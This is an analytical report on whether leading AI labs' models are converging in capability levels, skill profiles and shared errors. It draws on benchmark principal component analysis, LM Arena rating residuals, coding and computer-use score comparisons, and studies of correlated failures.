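Principal component analysis finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences in a table of scores. With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a point, with its coding score on one axis and its mathematics score on the other. If the points form a long, thin cloud, the first component is the line that runs along the cloud, and a model's position on that line replaces two scores with one. The second component runs at right angles to the first and captures differences that the first leaves out. The procedure is the same with dozens of benchmarks.

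In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied this method to the scores behind the ECI. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A model therefore gets a high value on this component by doing well across the benchmarks.

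Half the variance is a lot when there are many tests. If 20 benchmarks all had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the first component would account for

[1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5] / 20 = 52.5%

of the variance in their standardised scores, and the other 19 components would account for only 2.5% each.

Burnham also compared his components with those from random data of the same shape. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, and the later ones looked like noise. The table lists the benchmarks with the largest weights in the second component.

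| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating desktop software | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating desktop software | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
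| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

Burnham saw a mixture of strength at agent tasks and weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics, and a colleague who looked at the same table recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest "Claudiness" were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. These included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so "Claudiness" describes a model's profile of strengths and weaknesses, not its overall level of ability.

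Two of the four large positive weights belong to tests of computer use. SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in existing software, doesn't have one of the largest weights, and its scores mostly followed general capability. In this data, which ends before the redirections of 2026, Claude stood out more for operating computers and doing long jobs than for repairing code.

The result is fragile because few models have scores on every test. Burnham kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. Filling gaps this way makes the data look more regular than they are, and a component of borderline size could depend on how an analyst fills them.

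Data on newer models support part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general ECI with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, do better in software engineering than their general ECI would predict. They do worse in mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 score within one point of their general ECI, closer than earlier models. Anthropic's weakness in mathematics may therefore be disappearing while its strength in software remains.

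Some analysts went further in an online post in August 2026, fitting four abilities instead of one to a table of scores that included 2026 models and estimates for human test-takers. Long agent tasks and scientific knowledge came out as separate abilities, and the four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a single index did. But the table contained only about 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs produced different abilities until the analysts added assumptions, such as that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Including humans also made a single scale harder to fit, because people do well on some puzzles that models do badly on. The post is therefore stronger evidence that a single number is not enough than that there are exactly four abilities.

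### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. A lab can only raise that ability, which improves its model at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and a lab has to work on each one. Scores rise together because customers want all of them and the labs pay for all of them.

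AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and couldn't do anything else. Early large language models, by contrast, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another, though they learned only to predict text from the web.

Benchmark scores would look nearly the same whether models had a shared ability or labs improved each skill separately. Suppose coding and legal drafting had nothing in common, but every lab spent money on both each year. New models would beat old ones in both fields, and rich labs would beat poor ones in both. The scores would be strongly correlated without any shared ability. Principal component analysis would still find a large first component, because it uses only the scores and has no information about the work that raised them.

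The first component could also reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor in standard analyses seemed to stand for model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size affects several distinct capabilities, each of which affects test scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and predictions for tasks left out of the analysis became more accurate. Greater size may thus improve many separate capabilities at once. This effect probably matters less among the leading labs' flagship models, which presumably differ less in size than the models on the leaderboard.

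Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Anthropic's statement that it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat less for competition mathematics fits his reading. He finds the labs' spending on specialised training data more persuasive, though he accepts that labs could buy such data even if skills transfer well.

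A better test would check whether general capability predicts scores on an unusual task that no model had trained on, but outsiders can rarely identify such a task. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would bias any sample of unusual tests.

One case from July 2026 comes close to this test. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments, against a previous record of 7.8%. On Witness, a separate puzzle benchmark, it scored 43.4 and was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. A large rise in one underlying ability should have helped on both. Kaliaperumal suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, although Witness might measure something different.

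OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also improved unevenly. AI Central's *Convergent Evolution* compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command window, rose from 37.3% to 57.9%, while its score on Artificial Analysis's broad index rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made its largest gains in coding and agents that same week, and AI Central concludes that OpenAI and Google had independently aimed at both. But Astra also improved in mathematics, from 80.5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Neither a single ability that lifts every score nor a target limited to software explains this pattern well.

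### Differences in users' votes

To study profiles, an analyst has to adjust for the fact that some models are better overall and some kinds of task get higher scores from every model. Both effects can make models look alike or different for reasons unrelated to their profiles.

Jadhav and Danve (2026) did not make this adjustment in *The AI Skills Shift*. They gave 263 tasks covering 35 work skills to four models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, and concluded that the models had converged on similar skill profiles. Their main evidence is that the models' average scores were within 3.6 points of each other, which shows only that their levels were similar. In mathematics, Meta's model scored 82 and Google's 58. The scoring also rewarded longer answers, so all four models did better on hard tasks than on easy ones, and a flaw like that makes any set of models look alike.

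Raman and colleagues, whose paper also contains the theoretical game about competition between labs, make the adjustment with much more data. They analyse data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, covering 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. LM Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. Raman and colleagues use the eight categories with ratings available since 2024: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, conversations of several turns, and English.

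At each date they take every developer's highest-rated model and split its rating in each category into four parts:

θᵢₖ = δ + ηᵢ + γₖ + rᵢₖ

θᵢₖ is developer i's rating in category k, and δ is the overall average. ηᵢ is how far the developer is above or below that average, and γₖ is the corresponding difference for the category. The residual rᵢₖ is what remains of the rating after subtracting these three terms, and a developer's eight residuals describe its profile.

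Suppose Lab A has ratings of 1500 in coding and 1460 in creative writing, while Lab B has 1400 in both. The overall average is 1440. Lab A's average is 40 points above that and the coding average is 10 points above it, so we'd expect Lab A's coding rating to be 1490. Its actual rating is 1500, a residual of +10. Lab B's expected rating in creative writing is 1390, so its residual there is also +10. Lab B therefore counts as relatively strong in creative writing, even though its two ratings are equal and Lab A scores higher in both.

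Raman and colleagues then calculated the cosine between each pair of developers' residuals. The average was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when they randomly shuffled the residuals among developers within each category, so overall similarity was almost exactly what chance would produce. Both averages are slightly negative because the residuals in each category add up to zero, which means one developer's relative strength must be offset by weakness elsewhere in the group.

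The method removes whatever the labs have in common, so the near-zero result doesn't show that they lack a common profile. If every lab focused on coding and improved there equally, no residual would change. Elo ratings couldn't reveal such a shift anyway, because they measure only how models compare with each other. The result means that developers don't all depart from the average profile in the same way, which is true by definition.

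Developers fall into clusters whose models have similar relative strengths and weaknesses. Google's and Meta's models are relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are relatively strong at following instructions and handling longer queries, and weak in English. IBM's and Microsoft's are relatively strong in mathematics, and Nvidia's and Amazon's in English and coding.

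OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are close together in the LM Arena analysis but at opposite ends of Burnham's second component, Claudiness. Operating a desktop and working alone for hours largely define Claudiness, and none of the eight LM Arena categories involves either. So the two labs' models could have similar profiles as chatbots and different profiles as agents.

Some of the differences last. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 had a residual with the same sign in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic always relatively weak in English. If signs changed at random each quarter, we'd expect fewer than one such combination over two and a half years. The quarters aren't independent, because a developer's best model may stay the same from one to the next, but 29 is still far too many for chance.

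The size of the residuals is the best measure of whether profiles are becoming more alike. It rose at first and later fell, both for developers present throughout and for the full set. Some of the fall may only reflect that ratings narrowed overall, since smaller gaps between models leave less room for residuals.

### Catching up in weak categories

Raman and colleagues also tested whether labs improve most where they trail. For 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its highest-rated model, they compared the improvement in each category with the old model's gap to its best rival. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, a slope of 0.48 (standard error 0.117, plausible range roughly 0.25 to 0.71). The slope was steeper for releases in 2026 (0.85) than for those in 2025 (0.46).

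Regression to the mean could produce a slope like this without any real catching up. Suppose a model's true rating is 1400, but an unlucky run of votes puts it at 1390. Its gap to the leader then looks 10 points too large. If the lab's next model is no better but is accurately rated at 1400, it appears to have improved by 10 points. The same rating error therefore inflates both the gap and the improvement.

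Raman and colleagues corrected for this using LM Arena's own estimates of the error in each rating, which lowered the slope only from 0.487 to 0.480. They then measured the effect directly by splitting 116,257 individual votes from April to July 2025 into two random halves and rating the same models from each half. Since the models were the same, any apparent catching up between the halves had to come from noise. The noise produced a false slope of about 0.10, roughly a fifth of the slope in the main data. These votes covered only three of the eight categories, but noise of that size can't account for the result.

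The estimated slope of 0.48 may still be too high because of a different bias. The analysis compares each gap with the developer's usual gap in that category, which it estimates by averaging the gaps from about nine releases. When one of nine gaps is above their average, the other eight must on average be below it, so an unusually large gap will tend to be followed by smaller ones even if nothing is causing the gap to shrink.

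Because the comparison is with each developer's usual gap, catching up means moving back toward that gap. If a lab that normally trails by 30 points in creative writing falls 50 points behind, the slope implies that its next model will recover part of the extra 20, but not that the lab will ever close the usual 30. Developers can therefore catch up in this sense and still keep the same weaknesses for years.

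Labs also don't seem to respond to particular rivals. When Raman and colleagues separated the two parts of the gap, a weak old model predicted a large improvement, but a rival's strength did not predict improvement (coefficient −0.078, standard error 0.116). If labs were imitating whoever led a category, the others should have improved more when the leader was stronger. The finding is consistent with labs repairing their own weak spots, or with weak spots being the easiest to improve.

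### Coding and computer use, lab by lab

OpenAI turned towards coding in March 2026 and Google formed its coding team in April. It is hard to tell from scores before and after whether they gained on Anthropic, because tests quickly stop being useful and companies rarely run models under the same conditions. OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, while Kimi's July table lists it at 62.6%. A three-point difference between labs can come entirely from the software around the model and the time it has to work.

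*How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collects the companies' own figures for their positions before the redirections. Kaliaperumal gives SWE-bench Verified results for July 2026 from a single independent harness run by Vals AI. Journal du Net's September comparison, *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, includes only tests with comparable protocols. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports the figures that accompanied the November launch of Claude Fable 5.2.

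| Date and test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, SWE-bench Verified | 80.9 (Opus 4.5) | 80.0 (GPT-5.2) | 76.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Buntz |
| July 2026, SWE-bench Verified | 97.0 (Opus 5) | 96.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Not given | Kaliaperumal |
| July 2026, SWE-bench Pro | 80.0 (Fable 5) | 64.6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Not given | Kaliaperumal |
| September 2026, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8 (Fable 5.1) | 57.9 (GPT-6 Astra) | Not given | Journal du Net |
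| September 2026, OSWorld 2 (computer use) | 72.9 (Fable 5.1) | 72.6 (GPT-6 Astra) | Not given | Journal du Net |
| November 2026, FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9 (Fable 5.2) | 65.5 (GPT-6 Astra) | 61.2 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Hindustan Times |

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models. In July, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed by four of its 500 tasks. In the same month, Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 15 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the test. Models with nearly equal scores on one coding benchmark can differ widely on another. This may be why OpenAI saw Anthropic as a threat in March, although their models had scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified in December.

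In June, OpenAI trailed Anthropic by almost 22 points on SWE-bench Pro, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, a secondary source. By September, OpenAI's best model, Astra, was slightly ahead of Anthropic's best, Fable 5.1, on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and well ahead on FrontierSWE v2, where it scored 65.5 to Fable 5.1's 56.3. Anthropic retook the lead two months later with Fable 5.2.

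OpenAI and Anthropic were level in computer use in September. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra differed by 0.3 points on OSWorld 2, far less than the effect of a change in test conditions. OpenAI says Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for its predecessor. Journal du Net compares only these two companies, so it doesn't show where Google stands in computer use.

Google's progress in coding is less clear. It trailed Anthropic by 4.7 points on SWE-bench Verified in December and by 8.7 on FrontierSWE v2 in November, but a point doesn't mean the same on both tests. One way to compare the gaps is to count tasks solved per task failed. In December, Claude solved about 4.2 tasks for each one it failed and Gemini solved about 3.2, so Claude's rate was 1.3 times Gemini's. In November, the rates were 2.3 and 1.6, so Claude's was nearly 1.5 times Gemini's. Google had passed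 Anthropic's September model, but these results don't show it gaining on Anthropic's newest one.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, so the last row of the table was soon out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which Anthropic's system had switched to a fallback model.

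The order of events is consistent with OpenAI's change of target having improved its models' coding, but it can't prove this, because OpenAI also freed computing power in the spring, and the gap depends as much on Anthropic's release dates as on OpenAI's.

### How close the levels are

The leading labs' overall levels are now close. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the highest-rated and tenth-ranked models on LM Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Some of this would happen even if no lab caught up, because the tenth-best of several hundred models is closer to the top than the tenth-best of a few dozen. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose by a factor of 2.4, so the crowding near the top doesn't come only from a few labs releasing many models.

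LM Arena measures what voters prefer, but indices built from test scores show similar results. In December 2025, Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 on the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with overlapping margins of error. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four-point gap between Google and Anthropic equaled about three and a half months of progress. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 61 and 59 on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026.

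The leading model also changes often. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 beat it. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 161 in June 2026, one point more than GPT-5.5 Pro, giving Anthropic its first lead since June 2024.

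Leads are short partly because labs release models often, and a lab's new model can end the lead of its own previous one. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held first place at some point since the start of 2025, which would be unlikely if one of them were far ahead. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, second on its index.

Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag had not shrunk. At the usual rate of progress, 8 points takes almost seven months rather than four, but the two averages needn't match because progress comes in jumps.

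The gap was once much wider. SemiAnalysis compared models on four benchmarks from 2023 and set the period's best result on each to 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Meta's open Llama 2 averaged 39.9. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within 1.4 points of GPT-4o on the same scale, though OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier.

Open models lag by different amounts in different fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The four-month estimate for the general index dates from May, so the overall lag may have grown since then. Alternatively, open labs may have kept up best on the popular benchmarks that dominate a general index and fallen further behind on others.

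Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese labs disagree. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as almost completely closed. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Both could be right about the same models, because a few benchmark points look like a small gap but can take a lab months to gain if every lab improves quickly.

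### How far the profiles still differ

If the labs mainly share targets, their models should be most alike on coding and computer use and differ more elsewhere. The September comparison in Journal du Net fits this fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were 2.1 points apart on agentic coding and 0.3 on computer use. OpenAI's model led by 12 points on scientific work in a command window and by 10 on automating business processes, while Anthropic's led by almost 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. But these are only a handful of tests, and labs also train for science and business work.

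Several of these differences lasted only until the next release, so a comparison of profiles in any one month partly reflects which lab released a model last. Anthropic's score on AutomationBench, the business test, rose from 31.4% with Fable 5.1 to 51.4% with Fable 5.2. That moved Anthropic from 10 points behind GPT-6 Astra to 10 points ahead in about two months, though Hindustan Times reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led both with 53.9%. On the test of scientific work, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, passed Astra, and OpenAI then claimed a new record for GPT-6.2 Astra.

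The difference is larger in law. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as many assignments on Harvey's legal benchmark as Fable 5.2. OpenAI also says it trained Astra to follow the conventions of fields such as law and accounting. This is what we'd expect if targets determine profiles, but the benchmark's scoring exaggerates differences in legal skill, because a model passes an assignment only if it meets every requirement. If each assignment has 20 requirements and a model meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 36% of them. A model that meets each requirement 91.5% of the time passes only 17% of assignments, less than half as many.

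Kaliaperumal measured how much the differences matter to someone who can choose among models, using 14 benchmarks on which OpenAI had published scores for four of its own models and two of Anthropic's. The best single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6% of the top score on each test. Choosing the best model for every test would have added only 2.4 percentage points, and switching between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 was enough to get all of that gain. OpenAI chose the benchmarks, which probably favours its own model as the best all-rounder, but Claude Fable 5 still led on some of them.

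Usage has nevertheless become more spread out among AI companies. Raman and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, and calculated the effective number of companies in use, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four companies with equal shares count as 4, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as 1.9. The effective number rose by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026. Customers may have spread out because the models have different strengths, or because the models had become similar enough for customers to choose by price. OpenRouter also handles only a small part of all AI use, and sometimes chooses the model for the customer.

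Lasting differences are therefore better evidence of distinct profiles than usage or the gaps in a single month. Claude has been relatively strong in software engineering in most of its generations, including the latest that Epoch AI analysed in May. Its relative weakness in mathematics had almost disappeared by then. The leading labs' profiles have converged less completely than their levels, and the remaining differences are mostly modest.

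## Whether models from different labs fail on the same tasks

Models with nearly equal scores on one test can differ widely in ability. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google recently scored within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested the same four models on 100 new coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67%, GPT-6 Astra 64%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about a third. The new tasks were harder and allowed partial credit, but the four models clearly differed in ability.

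Researchers can learn more from results for individual tasks than from averages. They can see whether two models with the same score solved the same tasks, whether the models make the same mistakes, and how much a customer would gain by using both.

### Measuring error overlap

The usual measure of error overlap starts from observed agreement, the share of tasks on which two models either both succeed or both fail. Accurate models agree often even when their failures are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

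overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two models with accuracies a and b, expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). An overlap of 1 means the models succeed and fail on exactly the same tasks. Unrelated failures would give an overlap of 0, and a negative overlap means the models tend to fail on different tasks.

Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 tasks. Both succeed on 70 and both fail on 10, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the overlap is 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. Together the models solve 90 tasks, but they would solve 96 if their errors were independent, because both would fail on only 4.

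Two models can have an overlap of 0.375 without having anything in common, because the formula treats all tasks as equally hard. Imagine that 60 of the 100 tasks are so easy that both models always solve them, and that each model has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 40. On average, each model solves 80 tasks, both solve 70 and both fail on 10. These figures match the example, but they come entirely from differences in difficulty, and running one model twice would produce them too. A second lab's model therefore complements the first only if it adds more solved tasks than another attempt by the first would.

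Goel and colleagues point out that the formula also counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was. Their own measure, CAPA, keeps the same form but defines observed agreement as the probability that both models choose the same option. If the two models above answered questions with four options and always chose the same wrong option on the 10 they both missed, CAPA would be 0.42, leaving confidence aside. If they never did, it would be 0.13. Coding tasks have no list of options, so coding studies usually record only whether a model passed, which doesn't show whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

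### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, the first with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the second with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the first, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

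When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. A shared architecture added about 8 points on the first, the only one for which the architectures were known. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Hard questions alone could hardly produce such a match. A common origin seems more likely, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

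Random choice is too low a standard, however, because models pick some wrong options more often than others. If one of three wrong options gets 80% of wrong answers and the others get 10% each, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will match 66% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok. They ran each model five times on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide.

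Some excess agreement remained. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), it averaged about 0.14, both for pairs of models whose answers to open-ended prompts were closest in meaning and for pairs whose answers were furthest apart. Tieman and Markou also compared the structure of the models' writing by testing how well a program could compress two models' answers together. Excess agreement fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar structure to 0.086 for those with the least similar. The correction doesn't account for difficulty, because it assumes that two models' errors fall on unrelated questions. Shared errors on questions that are hard for every model therefore still count as excess agreement.

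Newer studies have conflicting results on whether the strongest models make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Judges from different leading labs had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading lab's judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. In this test, the correlation depended more on how good the two judges were than on whether they came from the same lab.

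*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the reverse on 62 tasks. The two most accurate models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker models averaged 0.90 with one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Any forecaster is likely to miss a surprising event, which raises that figure. The study compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on other questions.

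### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Models from different labs also give similar answers to questions that have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

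Answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original answers and found that pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models is therefore about what we'd expect from different ideas on the same subject.

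Part of the effect remained. In the original study, pairs of answers exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, though this comparison used repeated answers from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. The models may be repeating a human habit, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison.

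Difficulty can't explain this similarity, since these requests have no correct answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on text generated by other models as possible causes, but they do not establish the cause.

### Coding, task by task

The most detailed results for coding are in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 134 entries on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. The two best entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. They solved 378 of the same tasks, so each solved only 18 that the other didn't, and both failed on 86. Their overlap, by the formula above, is 0.78. Together they solved 414 tasks, whereas two entries with the same scores and independent errors would have solved about 478.

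Adding more entries helped only a little. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, and their results differed on the other 164. Together they solved 449 tasks, 53 more than the best single entry. In a typical pair from the 16 strongest entries, the better one solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, while their scores alone would lead us to expect 77.4%.

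These figures can't show that labs have converged, because each entry combines a model with a harness, and two entries may use the same model. The entries also date from 2023 to 2025, so they include none of the leading models of 2026.

Harnesses strongly affect which tasks a model solves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the leaderboard with nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, depending on the harness. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three small open models with six harnesses on 100 tasks. One of them, Qwen3-Coder, solved 79 tasks with at least one harness but only 5 with all six. For each model, the best harness solved 10 to 16 fewer tasks than the six did together. Combining the top ten entries in the study by Liu and colleagues added about 11 tasks per 100, so changing the harness can add as much as changing the model, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and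 models were different.

The best evidence on current models comes from ExpertCrowd-SWE, which ran every model five times on each task in the same harness. Vrdoljak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the task scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 14 of the 100 tasks, their scores differed by at least 40 points, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six. The two leading models therefore have some real differences in which coding tasks they do well, although their average scores are statistically tied. But the benchmark's creators chose tasks that were difficult for current models, which removed many easy tasks that both would have solved and probably made the two look less alike than they would on ordinary work.

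Which tasks a model solves also depends partly on chance. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) ran each model four times on each of 69 long coding tasks. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 17.8% of its runs but solved only 24.6% of the tasks at least once. A study that ran each model once would therefore count some tasks as solved by only one lab's model when the other lab's model would have solved them on another attempt. Thirty-eight of the tasks went unsolved by every model in all four runs.

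### Computer use and its nearest substitutes

In computer use, too, models with similar total scores can do well on different tasks. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across computers, phones and websites. GPT-6 Astra solved 201 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 200, but their strengths varied by platform. A company whose staff use one operating system could have good reason to prefer the model with the lower total.

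No published study seems to count the coding or computer-use tasks that only one lab's current flagship model can solve. The closest counts come from tests of agents that plan or control a robot's actions. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten models on 157 planning tasks, and *RobotWorld* (2026) tested five models on 84 robot tasks. The table compares their results with those for SWE-bench Verified.

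| Study | Tasks | Best alone | Two combined | All combined | Solved by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, top ten coding entries | 500 | 396 | 414 | 449 | 51 |
| *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, ten models | 157 | 126 | 137 | 142 | 15 |
| *RobotWorld*, five models | 84 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 63 |

GPT-6 Astra was the best single model on the planning tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon solved the most tasks that Astra failed. The other eight models together solved only five tasks that both Astra and Argon failed. Each model attempted each task only once, so a second attempt by Astra might have produced part of the gain from adding other models.

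In RobotWorld, Astra solved 16 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13. They had 8 solved tasks in common, whereas we'd expect only two or three if their errors were independent. Their overlap is 0.46, and the other three models solved no task that both Astra and Claude had missed. Claude solved five tasks that Astra failed, so a robot maker could get nearly a third more successes by using both models than by using Astra alone, provided it could tell in advance which model to use for each task.

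### Why models fail together

Faulty test items are the easiest cause to check. If a coding test rejects correct solutions, every model fails it, and the failure looks like a shared weakness. Models can also succeed together because they have memorised a published fix. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe two audits by OpenAI in 2026. In the first, OpenAI found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined, and signs that leading models had memorised solutions. In the other, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken.

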